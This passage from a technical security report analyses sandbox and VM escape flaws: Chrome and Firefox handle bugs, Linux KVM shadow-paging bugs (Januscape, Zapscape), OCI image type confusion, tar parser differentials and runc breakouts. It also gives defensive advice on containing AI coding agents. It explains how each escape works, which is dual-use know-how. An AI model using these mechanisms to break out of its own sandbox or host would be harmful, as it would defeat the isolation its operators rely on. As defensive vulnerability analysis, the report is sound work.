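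The attackers needed another exploit to take over the renderer first. Kaspersky never obtained it, because its researchers would have had to wait for a new wave of attacks and leave users exposed, so it is unknown whether the attack began in V8. Kaspersky was confident in March that a state sponsored the group, but did not name the state. It later linked the attackers' tools to Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company formerly called Hacking Team, mainly because the exploit and the program that loaded the spyware shared code with the company's Dante spyware. Google did not describe the attacks or identify the attackers when it released the fix. It opened its bug report to the public some months later, but its description in the public record hosted by MITRE (2025) still gives the cause only as "Incorrect handle provided in unspecified circumstances".

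### Refusing the reserved values

Google's patch stops Chrome from sending or receiving any pseudo handles because, according to its summary, "These values can be misinterpreted by OS functions". Checking in both directions covers both a hostile renderer that supplies such a value and a browser that sends one by accident, as in the example of the file that failed to open.

Chromium's guidelines apply the same rule to the rest of the code. Programmers should use a shared function to test for every pseudo handle, not just compare a value with −1. They should represent a missing handle as null (zero), which has no second meaning, and keep handles in a wrapper, a small object that can't hold a pseudo handle. A test in Chromium (2025) puts the values for the current process and thread, labelled "unrepresentable", into one of the message layer's handle objects and confirms that the object is empty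 afterwards. Such an object is a stronger repair than another check before DuplicateHandle, since code that receives it doesn't need to test for a value it can't contain.

The rule barely restricts legitimate software. A pseudo handle refers to whichever process or thread is using it, so a legitimate program has no reason to send one to another process.

### Looking for the same mistake in Firefox

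On the day of Google's fix, Firefox developer Andrew McCreight opened *Investigate Windows Chromium pseudo handle issue* on Mozilla's bug tracker. He had Kaspersky's outline and Google's patch, but no full account of the attack. Firefox also uses Mojo, but an older version without ipcz, so Mozilla could not simply copy the patch. Its developers had to work out what kind of mistake the patch corrected and look for the same kind of mistake in their own code.

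Yannis Juglaret, who took on the bug, soon suspected the Firefox function that accepts handles from other processes. He was not sure how the Chrome attack worked, but he wrote a fix anyway because it looked straightforward. The code in Juglaret, *Bug 1956398*, borrows Chromium's test for pseudo handles. According to a comment in the code, fuzzers had found problems with values other than the two that stand for the current process and thread, which supports rejecting all pseudo handles.

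McCreight also checked the other places where Firefox's privileged process copies a handle from a less privileged one, including code for files, the Windows registry, shared memory and crash reports. Another developer suggested that a copy could be dangerous if the privileged process then used the handle in a way that weakened its own security, or if it passed the handle back to the less privileged one. One of the suspicious cases turned out to be harmless because Windows checks whether the object is the type the function needs and returns an error if it isn't.

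The function that Juglaret had suspected did contain a flaw, which Mozilla (2025) announced as CVE-2025-2857 on March 27, two days after Google's fix, and rated critical. An attacker who controlled one of Firefox's less privileged processes could make the privileged one return "an unintentionally powerful handle". The flaw affected only Windows. Mozilla's advisory mentions exploitation in the wild, but of the Chrome flaw. Help Net Security's *Critical Firefox, Tor Browser sandbox escape flaw fixed (CVE-2025-2857)* found no indication of attacks on Firefox. Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox, also needed the fix.

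Mozilla's search went quickly partly because the two browsers share some ancestry in this code, and it might have taken longer in an unrelated product. Still, the case shows that a short explanation of a repair can be enough to find the same mistake elsewhere. Mozilla learned more from the title of Google's patch, "Avoid receiving or sending sentinel handle values", than from the official description. (A "sentinel" in programming is a reserved value.) If Google had said only that it had fixed a flaw in Mojo, Firefox's developers would have had little to search for.

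After the release, Juglaret tested DuplicateHandle directly and changed his mind about who was responsible. When the caller duplicates −1 from another process, the function returns a handle to that process, as Microsoft documents. When the caller duplicates −2, the function returns a handle to the caller's own thread. This arguably follows from Microsoft's general rule that −2 means the thread using it, but Juglaret could find no mention of the behavior in the documentation for duplication. The behavior also contradicts the assumption that duplicating a handle only shares what the sender already has.

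Juglaret asked Microsoft to make the function fail in such cases, which would have protected every program that uses it. Microsoft replied that it planned to clarify the documentation, and as far as Juglaret understood, the behaviour would stay the same. At the end of mccr8's bug report, application developers therefore still each have to filter the values themselves. Microsoft gave no reason in its reply. Changing an old function can break programs that rely on its quirks, though it is hard to see why many would rely on this one.

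### A second flaw in the same place

Google's first repair did not make handle passing safe. On April 22, four weeks after the fix, a researcher known as Micky reported another way out of the Windows sandbox through ipcz, CVE-2025-4609. According to *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* (Cimpanu, 2025), Micky said the March flaw had inspired the search. Google patched the new flaw in mid-May, and fixes were also released for other Chromium-based browsers, including Edge, Opera and Brave. As Kovacs reported in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*, Google called it a "very complex logic bug" and paid $250,000, the maximum reward for a Chrome sandbox escape. Google's largest single reward in 2024 was $110,000.

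The official description (MITRE, 2025) is almost word for word the one for the March flaw, including the "unspecified circumstances". The technical causes may still differ, since Google described this bug as very complex, which suggests that it was more complicated than a forgotten pseudo handle. In both flaws, Chrome provided a handle it should not have provided.

| | CVE-2025-2783 | CVE-2025-2857 | CVE-2025-4609 |
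|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Chrome | Firefox | Chrome |
| Fixed in 2025 | March 25 | March 27 | Mid-May |
| Severity, out of 10 | 8.3 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Known attacks | Yes | No | No |
| Type of weakness | "Not enough information" | Exposure of a resource to the wrong sphere (CWE-668) | Incorrect permissions on a critical resource (CWE-732) |

The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the scores and weakness types to the public records. The scores are a poor guide to which flaw mattered most, since the only flaw attackers are known to have used has the lowest score. MITRE's *Incorrect handle could lead to sandbox escapes* (2025) shows that the Firefox flaw got its 10 because CISA judged that an attack would be easy and require no action by the user. CISA judged that an attack on the March flaw in Chrome, which followed a similar pattern, would be difficult and require the user's participation.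 The weakness types are not much more helpful because they describe the result, which is access to a resource that should have been off limits. Anyone searching the catalogue for interpretation conflicts would miss all three flaws.

Besides patching the two flaws, Google's engineers "fixed some structural weaknesses in ipcz handle-passing" as a follow-up to the March flaw, according to *Q2 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025). Chromium's change log also lists a change by Chrome engineer Alex Gough that makes ipcz validate enum fields, which hold numbers that stand for named options. Such numbers had also caused bugs in V8's trusted code.

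In *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, a conference talk about both Chrome flaws, Gough predicted that once engineers have fixed all the memory-safety bugs, "only logic bugs will remain". Chrome's developers are moving some of this code to a memory-safe language, and in early 2026 Chrome Security reported a first version of a Mojo client in Rust. But −2 is a valid integer in Rust, and passing it to Windows doesn't break the language's memory rules. A Rust programmer would still have to know that Windows reserves the value and define a handle type that cannot hold it.

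## Linux KVM: a cached page table reused in the wrong role

A company that rents out virtual machines has to keep each customer's machine within its own memory. On Linux servers, this is often done by KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine), the part of the Linux kernel that lets the kernel act as a hypervisor. KVM has the host kernel's full privileges, so a mistake in how it tracks one guest's memory can endanger the host and every other guest on it. In July 2026, security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed such a mistake, CVE-2026-53359, or "Januscape", which had been in the kernel for about 16 years. As with the Windows handle −2, a number had two possible meanings and privileged software used the wrong one.

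### Page tables and shadow page tables

Programs don't use the addresses of physical memory directly. Each program has its own virtual addresses, and the processor converts them with page tables, which the operating system writes. Memory is divided into pages, normally of 4,096 bytes, and a page table records which physical page, or frame, holds each virtual page. Suppose a program reads address 20,500. This is byte 20 of page 5, because 20,500 = 5 × 4,096 + 20. If the table's entry for page 5 contains frame 812, the processor reads physical address

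812 × 4,096 + 20 = 3,325,972.

A program cannot reach a frame that none of its entries contains, and this is how an operating system keeps programs apart.

On 64-bit processors from Intel and AMD, a lowest-level page table has 512 entries, each mapping a 4 KB page, so the table covers 2 MB of memory. Higher-level tables point to lower-level ones. An entry one level up can also map a 2 MB block, called a large page, without a lower-level table.

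The operating system inside a virtual machine also writes page tables, but their entries refer to guest frames. The hypervisor decides where each guest frame is in the host's memory, so every access needs two translations, from virtual address to guest frame and from guest frame to host frame. Modern processors can do both in hardware, with a feature that Intel calls EPT and AMD calls NPT. KVM can then let the guest write anything in its own tables, because the processor still translates the result through KVM's table.

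Nested virtualization, in which a guest runs virtual machines of its own, adds a third translation, but the hardware still does only two. So KVM has to merge two of the three, according to *The x86 kvm shadow mmu* in the Linux kernel documentation. For example, the guest's table may put frame 7 of its inner virtual machine in guest frame 40, while KVM has put guest frame 40 in host frame 9013. KVM then writes a shadow page table that maps 7 straight to 9013, and the processor uses that table. The shadow table's contents depend on a table that the guest controls and can change, so KVM is converting untrusted input into address translations.

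### One frame number with two meanings

KVM builds shadow tables in pieces as the guest uses its memory, and keeps the pieces for reuse. Each piece is a shadow page, which has 512 entries and a short description of their purpose, including a guest frame number and a role. The role describes how to interpret the page, including its level in the hierarchy, the access it permits, several processor settings, and a bit called "direct".

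If the direct bit is set, the shadow page maps a contiguous range of guest memory, and the frame number is the start of that range. KVM needs such a page when, for example, a guest uses a 2 MB large page but the host has only small pages to back it. If the bit is clear, the shadow page mirrors one of the guest's page tables, and the frame number is the location of that table.

| Role | Meaning of frame number 5120 | Guest frame that entry 3 covers |
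|---|---|---|
| Direct | The first of 512 consecutive frames | 5123 |
| Not direct | The frame that holds the guest's page table | Whatever the guest's table contains, such as 70,216 |

For a direct page with frame number g, KVM can calculate the guest frame behind entry i:

frame(i) = g + i

KVM cannot calculate the frame numbers for the other kind of page table, because a guest can list its frames in any order. So KVM stores the frame number for each entry separately.

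KVM also keeps a "reverse map", an index of shadow entries by guest frame, so that when the host swaps out a page of memory, KVM can find every shadow entry that leads to it. Before KVM discards a shadow page, it must delete that page's entries from the index. If KVM wrongly applies the formula to an entry that covers frame 70,216, it looks under 5123 and finds nothing to delete. The index then still contains a pointer to memory that KVM is about to release.

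### Two repairs to one check

When KVM needs a shadow page, it first checks whether one is already in place. Until May 2026, it reused any lower-level shadow page it found there. Christopherson, in *KVM*, the message accompanying the first repair, explains that the code relied on an existing page having the correct frame number. The number could be wrong only if KVM had failed to remove an outdated entry. This was not supposed to happen, but a guest could cause it by changing its own tables.

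This assumption was in the first version of KVM, in Linux 2.6.20, and at first it was "only an imprecision". At the time, KVM stored the frame numbers for every shadow page, including direct ones, so it could find the right entries in its index even after reusing the wrong page. In 2010, in Linux 2.6.36, KVM's developers stopped storing the numbers for direct pages because the formula made them redundant. This saved some memory, but it also removed the data that had kept the old mistake harmless.

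Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul of Amazon reported the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-46113, and Sean Christopherson of Google wrote the fix. With the fix, KVM compares the existing page's frame number with the one it needs and, if they differ, replaces the old page with another.

The first fix did not compare roles, so KVM could still use a direct page numbered 5120 in place of a page that was supposed to mirror the guest's table in frame 5120. Kim reported this second mismatch, which Bonzini (2026), in *KVM*, describes as "a similar hole". Paolo Bonzini, a KVM maintainer at Red Hat, wrote a second fix that adds the missing comparison on June 26, about seven weeks after the first.

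| Difference between the existing page and the one KVM needs | Original code | After the fix for CVE-2026-46113 | After the fix for CVE-2026-53359 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |
| Frame number | Reuse | Replace | Replace |
| Role only | Reuse | Reuse | Replace |

In the earlier code, KVM decided whether to reuse the existing page before it worked out which role it needed. Bonzini moved the role calculation ahead of that decision. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* describes the repair as a one-line addition, which is fair, since most of the other changed lines only rearrange code.

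A shadow page is identified by the pair (g, r), where g is the frame number and r is the role. The meaning of g depends on r, so a check that compares only g can match 5120 with 5120 even when one is the start of a block of memory and the other is the location of a table. Christopherson's repair addressed the reported failure, in which the frame number was wrong. Finding the other flaw would have required asking more broadly what the rest of KVM assumes about a page that passes the check. The code that deletes index entries depends on the role as well as the frame number.

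KVM's developers already knew that both parts mattered. The ordinary search for a cached shadow page compares both, and the kernel documentation explains that the role includes certain processor settings so that the search won't return pages created under different settings. Only the shortcut for a page already in place failed to compare the role. V8's pointer tables rely on a similar label, the type tag, but V8 checks the tag as part of the calculation that produces a usable address, whereas in KVM the role was available but a programmer had to remember to compare it.

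Bonzini's repair compares the whole role, which KVM packs into a single number, and not just the direct bit behind Kim's report, so it also covers differences that nobody had shown to be dangerous. An overly strict comparison may make KVM replace a page it could have kept. That takes some time, but it seems worthwhile given what a wrong match can do.

### Use-after-free as the result

CISA classified Januscape as a use-after-free (CWE-416), according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026). The label is accurate, since KVM ends up following a pointer into memory it has released, but it describes only the last stage of the failure. The cause is a confusion of roles, since the fix changes which pages KVM treats as interchangeable and leaves the code that releases memory unchanged. In this report's terms, the bug is closest to type confusion, with the role serving as the type. A severity note in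 the same record calls it "role-confusion/use-after-free", which covers both the cause and the result.

Kim's public demonstration crashed the host from inside a guest. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for researchers, reported that Kim also had an unreleased exploit that ran code on the host. On July 8 the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks. Google paid $250,000 for the report, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), so it evidently took seriously the claim that Kim could run code on the host.

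Two severity scores for the vulnerability differ only in how hard an attack is judged to be. MITRE's record gives 8.8 out of 10, on the reasoning that an attacker in a vulnerable guest controls everything the attack needs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* gives 7.8 because Red Hat rated the attack's complexity as high.

### A third flaw involving the role

On August 6, Kim disclosed another flaw in KVM's shadow paging, CVE-2026-64561, or "Zapscape". It is separate from Januscape, and a kernel with both earlier fixes could still have it. The flaw again involved the role, but this time KVM copied the role when it should not have.

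One bit of the role marks a shadow page as invalid, meaning KVM should no longer use it. Before freeing up room for new shadow pages, KVM checked this bit on the top-level page, the root. Freeing up room could invalidate the root, but KVM continued without checking again. As in the V8 double fetches, a value could change after trusted code had checked it. New shadow pages take their role from their parent, so pages created under the invalid root were marked invalid from the start, even though KVM had put them on its list of active pages.

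The kernel developers' description, reproduced in Red Hat's *KVM* (2026), dates the mistake to 2008. The mistake became seriously dangerous only in 2020, when Linux 5.9 introduced a rule that invalid pages never appear on the active list. As with CVE-2026-46113, an old false assumption did little harm until developers changed other code in a way that relied on it. Reviewing only the new code would probably not have revealed either problem, because the false assumption was elsewhere.

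The fix moves the check to after KVM has made room. In September the developers also stopped new pages from inheriting the invalid mark and added a warning for cases where the parent is invalid, according to *CVE-2026-80726* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws. Most of the role describes how to interpret a page, and a child page can often take this information from its parent with adjustments. But the role also includes the invalid mark, which describes the condition of one particular page.

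According to The Hacker News (2026), Zapscape is in KVM and does not depend on QEMU, a program that emulates a guest's devices. The Januscape repair was also in KVM's code, so a smaller device emulator would not have removed either flaw.

### Exposed systems and interim protection

Januscape affects KVM only on x86 processors, the family made by Intel and AMD. The host must expose nested virtualization to the guest, and the attacker needs administrator rights inside the guest, which public cloud customers normally have. Nesting matters because it brings the older shadow paging code back into use, as the University of Michigan explains. Without nesting, modern hosts let the hardware do both translations and have little use for shadow paging.

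Arnold (2026) points out in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, a post for Ubuntu Linux users, that even machines running no virtual machines can be at risk. An ordinary user with permission to start a virtual machine may be able to exploit the flaw to gain full control of the host. By default, Ubuntu gives this permission only to privileged users. Ordinary containers also lack it, but privileged containers may have it.

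The role flaw affects Linux from version 2.6.36 onwards. MITRE's *CVE-2026-46113* (2026) dates the frame-number flaw to 2.6.20, where the false assumption began. Linux developers maintain several older series of the kernel and copy security fixes into them, so each series has its own first repaired release:

| Kernel series | Frame-number fix (CVE-2026-46113) | Role fix (CVE-2026-53359) |
|---|---|---|
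| 5.15 | 5.15.222 | 5.15.222 |
| 6.1 | 6.1.175 | 6.1.177 |
| 6.6 | 6.6.140 | 6.6.144 |
| 6.12 | 6.12.88 | 6.12.95 |
| 6.18 | 6.18.30 | 6.18.38 |
| 7.0 | 7.0.7 | None listed |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1.3 |

A kernel version between those in the two columns, such as 6.12.90, has only half the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-53359* lists 6.12.94 as the standard kernel package for one Debian release, one version short of the full fix, although Debian's separate security channel already had a fixed version. A kernel with an older version number can still be fixed, because Linux distributors often add a fix without moving to a newer kernel version. The University of Michigan therefore advised administrators to check the package's change log.

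Fixes took longest to reach the oldest kernels. In a covering note for the 5.15 patches, also titled *KVM*, Bonzini (2026) wrote that the frame-number fix was fairly simple in current Linux only because developers had spent years cleaning up the surrounding code. He added that fixing the old code from scratch was not really feasible, so the 5.15 series needed eight patches, most of which brought in parts of that cleanup. In a reply on July 23, titled *Re*, Senozhatsky (2026) noted that newer series had both fixes while 5.10 and 5.15 still needed them. MITRE's record for the role flaw, as updated on October 3, lists a repaired 5.15 release but none for 5.10.

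Administrators who could not update could instead disable nested virtualization, a setting in KVM's Intel and AMD modules. Changing it on a running host means stopping the virtual machines first. This option was important in the first week because on July 11, five days after the public disclosure, fixes were still pending for all seven Ubuntu releases that Arnold listed. Disabling it is a problem for guests that need to run their own virtual machines. An AI agent that only compiles and tests ordinary programs doesn't need to, so its operator can leave nesting off permanently and keep most of this code out of the agent's reach.

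Doing so may be worthwhile even on a fully updated host. On November 21, KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* reported another flaw in nested virtualization, this time only on AMD hosts, that lets a nested guest reach the host's memory. Debian's stable releases did not yet have the fix, and the interim protection was again a module setting.

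## Container images and archives: one file, two readings

Containers have no hypervisor, but tools on the host still have to interpret each container's image before the container starts. Researchers have found flaws in these tools that allowed one file to be read in two ways. They have also found ways for a container to break out to its host, but most of these came from mistakes about which file a name refers to.

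### What a digest identifies

The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body, maintains the standard formats for container images. An image has one or more layers, which are archives of files that the host unpacks on top of one another, and a configuration document with settings such as the command to run. The image's manifest is a short JSON document that, according to the *OCI Image Manifest Specification*, refers to one configuration and an ordered list of layers for one processor architecture and operating system.

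An image index, one level higher, lists manifests for different platforms and has no layers of its own. The example in the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Index Specification* lists one manifest for amd64 processors and another for ppc64le. A developer can publish both under one name, and each machine selects the manifest for its platform.

Images are stored on servers called registries. A client can request an image by its tag, a readable name such as "latest" that may refer to a different image next week, or by its digest. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors* defines the digest of some content C, using the recommended algorithm, as

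digest(C) = "sha256:" + hex(SHA-256(C))

SHA-256 turns any sequence of bytes into a 256-bit digest, written as 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sequences with the same digest. A client that got the digest from a trusted source can therefore download the content from an untrusted one, recalculate the digest and reject the content if the digests differ. Every reference inside a manifest or an index also includes a digest, so the digest of an index fixes the contents of every file that the index references, directly or indirectly.

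However, a digest identifies bytes and not their meaning. The OCI publishes a digest beginning with 44136fa3 for the two-character JSON document {}. Adding a space between the braces changes the digest completely, but any JSON parser will still read an empty object. The worst likely result is an unnecessary download. CVE-2021-41190 was the reverse problem, in which the same bytes, with the same digest, had two meanings.

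### A document with two types

Manifests and indexes are both JSON documents, and until November 2021 they did not have to contain anything that identified their type. The registry sent the type in the HTTP Content-Type header, a line of metadata that precedes the document. According to OSV's *GHSA-mc8v-mgrf-8f4m* (2021), the header alone determined how software treated the document.

A manifest has a field called "layers" and an index has one called "manifests". Nothing prevented a document from having both.

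| Content-Type header | Field the client uses | What the client runs |
|---|---|---|
| Image manifest | "layers" | The image made of those layers |
| Image index | "manifests" | An image from the list, chosen by platform |

The digest check passes in both cases because the header is not part of the document. The result depends on both the document C and the declared type t, but the digest fixes only C. Whoever controls the registry chooses t and can change it for each download.

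This is a problem for anyone who approves images by digest. Suppose a company's scanner downloads such a document as a manifest, finds harmless layers and records the digest as safe. A server later requests the same digest, receives the document with the other header and runs an image that nobody has scanned. As with the duplicate JSON key, the scanner and the server use different parts of the same document. Docker Scout's *GHSA-qq97-vm5h-rrhg*, an advisory for registry software, warns that the flaw could undermine attestations (signed statements about an image) that assume equal digests mean equal images.

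The same advisory traces the flaw to an oversight in an earlier revision of the image specification, which had removed mediaType, a field inside the document that identified its type. Batts (2021), in *CVE-2021-41190 OCI distribution and image spec*, announced revised specifications that restored the field and encouraged its use. The digest covers a type recorded inside the document, so nobody can change the type without changing the digest. The Open Container Initiative's revised rules for registries also require a client that uploads a document with this field to send a matching header. A client that downloads such a document should reject it if the field and header differ.

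The field is still only recommended. Batts describes its return as a "non-breaking change", and requiring it would have invalidated images already in use. For documents without the field, the advisories suggest rejecting any that could be read both ways. Docker Engine, the program that runs containers on many servers, has rejected such documents since version 20.10.11, according to Docker Scout's *GHSA-xmmx-7jpf-fx42*.

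The current specification also covers clients that already expect a certain type. Each entry in an index includes the type of the document it refers to, and the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Media Types* advises clients to use that type instead of a conflicting header, provided the digest matches. When a client requests the first document in a download with only a tag or a digest, it has no expected type and still depends on the header unless the mediaType field is present.

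OSV's record gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.0 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-41190* gives it 5, because Red Hat considers an attack easier and thinks it would need no user action, but still rates the impact on its products as low. Both scores are based on a small effect on data integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. An attacker could use the flaw to substitute one image for another, but the substitute would still run in an isolated container with the usual restrictions.

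The official classification, type confusion (CWE-843), fits because clients treated one kind of document as another. But Red Hat's page also includes a standard warning that type confusion can lead to reads and writes outside a memory buffer, which has little to do with this case. Someone who reads only the label could easily think the flaw was much more dangerous than it was.

### Two sizes for one file

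Each layer is normally a tar archive, a format that dates from the days of magnetic tape. The archive is one long stream of entries. Each entry has a 512-byte header, with details such as the file's name and size, followed by the file's contents, padded to a multiple of 512 bytes. There is no table of contents, so a program finds the next header by counting forward from the current one. If a file's contents start at position p and its size is s, the next header is at

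p + 512 × ⌈s / 512⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the program has the wrong size, it looks for the next header in the wrong place.

A tar archive can give two sizes for the same file. The older header format, ustar, stores a file's size in up to eleven octal (base 8) digits, which limits files to 8¹¹ − 1 bytes, or about 8.6 billion. A later format, PAX, puts an extra header before the ordinary one. Values in the extra header replace those in the ustar header, and can include a size with no such limit. A program that supports PAX should therefore use the PAX size whenever there is one.

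In August 2025 the security company Edera found that a family of tar libraries for the Rust programming language parsed PAX headers but used the size in the ustar header to find the next entry. Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* describes what happens if the PAX header correctly gives a file's size and the ustar header gives zero. The library skips no bytes and treats the beginning of the file's contents as the next header. Usually that would cause an error. But if the file is itself a tar archive, its contents begin with a valid header, and the library extracts the inner archive's files as though they belonged to the outer one.

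| Position | A scanner that uses the PAX size | The vulnerable library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outer file | Outer file |
| 2 | Inner archive, as one file | Inner archive, apparently empty |
| 3 | Next file | First file from the inner archive |
| 4 | | Second file from the inner archive |
| 5 | | Next file |

Tar headers sit in the same stream as file contents, so a program can tell a header from contents that look like one only by counting bytes correctly. OSV's *CVE-2025-62518* (2025) classifies the flaw as type confusion, and RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust packages, tags it as a parser differential. Both labels are reasonable, because the vulnerable library used a different size from other tar programs and therefore treated a file's contents as a header.

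The flaw has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. The worst case Edera describes involves uv, a popular Python package installer that used one of the affected libraries. A hidden settings file could overwrite the legitimate one during installation, and the installer would then run an attacker's code on the developer's machine. Edera also describes cases involving container-testing tools that unpack image layers, and systems that scan an archive with one program and extract it with another. In all these cases, the extra files end up in the directory where the archive is unpacked. They do harm only if another program relies on them, so this flaw doesn't break a running container's isolation either. One project that Edera contacted was unaffected because it never used the library to unpack files to disk.

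Edera's patch makes the library prefer the PAX size, check that the two headers are consistent, and check the boundaries between entries more strictly.

### Patching a family of abandoned copies

Normally the maintainers of a library publish a fix, and everybody who uses the library installs it. Here there were four related libraries, each descended from the one before:

| Library | Condition when Edera published | Repair |
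|---|---|---|
| async-tar | The original | Its maintainer wrote a patch |
| tokio-tar | Abandoned, with over 5 million downloads | None |
| krata-tokio-tar | Edera's own copy, about to be archived | Edera wrote a patch |
| astral-tokio-tar | Actively maintained by Astral, the company behind uv | Fixed in version 0.5.6 |

Edera had patches ready within a day, but neither async-tar nor tokio-tar listed a contact for security reports, so it had to find people who could apply them. Somebody connected with tokio-tar replied on the second day and received the patch. Edera also warned some of the larger projects that depended on the libraries, and published its findings on October 21, after 60 days. RustSec's *tokio-tar parses PAX extended headers incorrectly, allows file smuggling* lists no repaired version, so users of tokio-tar, the most popular copy, had to switch to a different library.

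The libraries were written in Rust, but this did not prevent the flaw because, as with the Windows value −2, there was no memory error. Both sizes were ordinary integers, so the compiler could not tell that one should have replaced the other. A programmer could reduce the risk by calculating the size once and passing only the result to the rest of the code, much as Chromium's handle wrapper gives other code only handles that are safe to use.

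For projects that could not upgrade, Edera recommended the standard Rust library, called tar, which handled this case correctly. Five months later its developers found that it had nearly the opposite flaw. GitLab's *tar-rs incorrectly ignores PAX size headers if header size is nonzero* (2026) explains that the tar library used the PAX size only if the ustar size was zero. For two example files whose PAX size is 10,240 bytes, the libraries would have used these sizes:

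| Size in the ustar header | astral-tokio-tar before its fix | astral-tokio-tar after its fix | tar before its fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| 512 | 512 | 10,240 | 512 |

In the second row, the two libraries agreed until one of them was corrected to follow the format's rules. The correction created a new disagreement that an attacker could try to use. Repairing one program can therefore remove its parser differentials with some programs and create new ones with others. The new flaw was less serious, with a score of 5.1 in RustSec's *tar-rs incorrectly ignores PAX size headers if header size is nonzero*, which lists version 0.4.45 as the fix.

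More flaws of the same kind followed in 2026. RustSec's *PAX Header Desynchronization in astral-tokio-tar* describes a mistake that could make files visible to that library but not to others, or the reverse. Its developers fixed it in version 0.6.1. In version 0.6.2 they fixed another, in which the library applied a PAX size to whichever header came next, even if that header belonged to another piece of metadata and not to the file. OSV's *GHSA-3cv2-h65g-fgmm*, the advisory for the second flaw, tells users to upgrade to "version 0.6.1 or newer", but version 0.6.1 still has the flaw. In July, OSV's *GHSA-35rm-7j9c-2f7m* (2026) reported a very similar mistake in async-tar.

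Even maintainers who were looking for this kind of mistake did not find every instance at once, partly because tar has acquired several kinds of extra header over the years, and each can change the meaning of what follows. An operator who scans archives before use can avoid the problem by extracting the archive once, scanning the extracted files, and passing on those files instead of the archive. The later program then uses the same files that were scanned and does not need to interpret the archive itself.

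### Names that led to the wrong file

Several flaws in runc, the small program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers, have let programs escape from them. Its job is difficult because it needs the host's privileges to set up a container but has to work with files from the container's image.

Linux programs can refer to a file in two ways. A path, such as /dev/null, is a name that the kernel looks up each time a program uses it. The result can change between uses, and a symbolic link can redirect the lookup to another path. A file descriptor is a number that refers to a file the program has already opened. It keeps referring to that file even if the path later leads to a different one.

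Linux provides a path to the program file of each running process. In CVE-2019-5736, when runc entered a container, that path led to runc's file on the host. A malicious container could use the path to overwrite runc, and the host would run the attacker's version the next time it started a container. The developers changed runc to run from a protected copy of itself, so the container could no longer reach the original.

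CVE-2024-21626 was mainly a file descriptor leak. While starting a container, runc accidentally left open a descriptor for a directory on the host. An image's settings include a working directory, the folder in which its program starts. A hostile image could set this to a path that led through the open descriptor, so the program started in the host's file system. The fixed version of runc closes such descriptors and checks that the working directory is inside the container.

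Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, announced three more flaws on November 5, 2025. All three could let a container write to files in /proc that runc is supposed to protect (Sarai, 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*). These files give access to the kernel rather than to data stored on a disk, and writing to some of them changes settings for the whole host.

**CVE-2025-31133** was a flaw in how runc hides sensitive files in /proc. runc covers each one with the container's /dev/null, a device that discards anything written to it, but it did not properly check that the file at that path was really the null device. If an attacker replaced it with a symbolic link to a different file in /proc, runc exposed that file to the container with write access. While fixing this, the developers found that if /dev/null was missing, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive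 file uncovered.

**CVE-2025-52565** was a similar mistake in how runc sets up the container's console. A path was supposed to lead to a terminal, but an attacker could replace it with a link too.

**CVE-2025-52881** let an attacker redirect runc's own writes to the wrong file. Linux can attach a security label to a process to restrict what it may do, and runc sets the label by writing to a file in /proc. If an attacker redirected that write, the container ran without its label or, in a worse version, runc changed a setting on the host. The developers had fixed an earlier version of this attack by checking that the file was a genuine /proc file, but not that it was the correct one. Ubuntu's *runC vulnerabilities* (2025) describes that fix as incomplete. The first repair to KVM's shadow pages had the same weakness, since it compared a page's frame number but not its role.

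Sarai writes that the developers knew such an attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences as future work, but that somebody reported the flaw before they had finished a fuller defence. The repair took more than 20 patches, and the developers also reviewed every other write that runc performs. The safer way of looking up a path fails if another program renames or mounts something at the wrong moment, so runc has to retry. The first patches allowed 32 attempts, and containers sometimes failed to start on very busy machines. The worst failure rate in Sarai's tests was about 3%, and the final release allowed more attempts.

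An attacker needs some control over how the container's files are mounted. An untrusted image can provide it, and so can a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building an image. A coding agent would not normally have this control if it only runs commands in a finished container, but it would if developers also let it write Dockerfiles and build images from them on the host.

### Confused names and excess privilege

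The runc flaws support the claim that representation confusion can break container isolation, but only if the term includes confusion about names. In the three flaws from 2025, runc used a path to refer to one file, but the kernel followed it to another. This is fairly similar to the Chrome handle flaw, in which Chrome's message code and Windows interpreted −2 differently. The 2019 flaw is a weaker example, because the path led where Linux was designed to send it, and the mistake was letting a container use it. The 2024 flaw is only partly an example, because the confusion over the working directory would have been harmless if runc had not left the descriptor open.

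OSV's *CVE-2025-52565* gives that flaw yet another classification, the official one, listing it under CWE-61 and CWE-363, which cover symbolic links and race conditions, where the outcome depends on timing. Security engineers recognised both problems long before containers existed, and a reader could reasonably object that "representation confusion" adds little to those names. The broader term is useful mainly for comparing the repairs, because in each case privileged software has to confirm that it has the intended object and then keep using it.

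The damage these flaws can do also depends heavily on privilege. For the flaws in how runc hides files and sets up the console, Sarai recommends user namespaces, a Linux feature that can make the administrator inside a container an ordinary user outside it. An attacker can still cause runc to expose the wrong file, but the kernel then blocks the write. For the redirected writes, Sarai suggests running runc itself without administrator rights. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure, so their policy is not to count such escapes as security flaws. On that view, the underlying mistake is giving a container's administrator the same identity as the host's, and the confusion over names is only the immediate cause.

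The evidence is much weaker for confusion over formats and types. CVE-2021-41190 and TARmageddon show that a host can approve one set of files and use another, even when every digest is correct. This can put hostile code inside a container, or on a developer's machine if the archive is unpacked there, but neither flaw lets code already running in a container escape.

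## Script sandboxes in agent software: host objects and unchecked types

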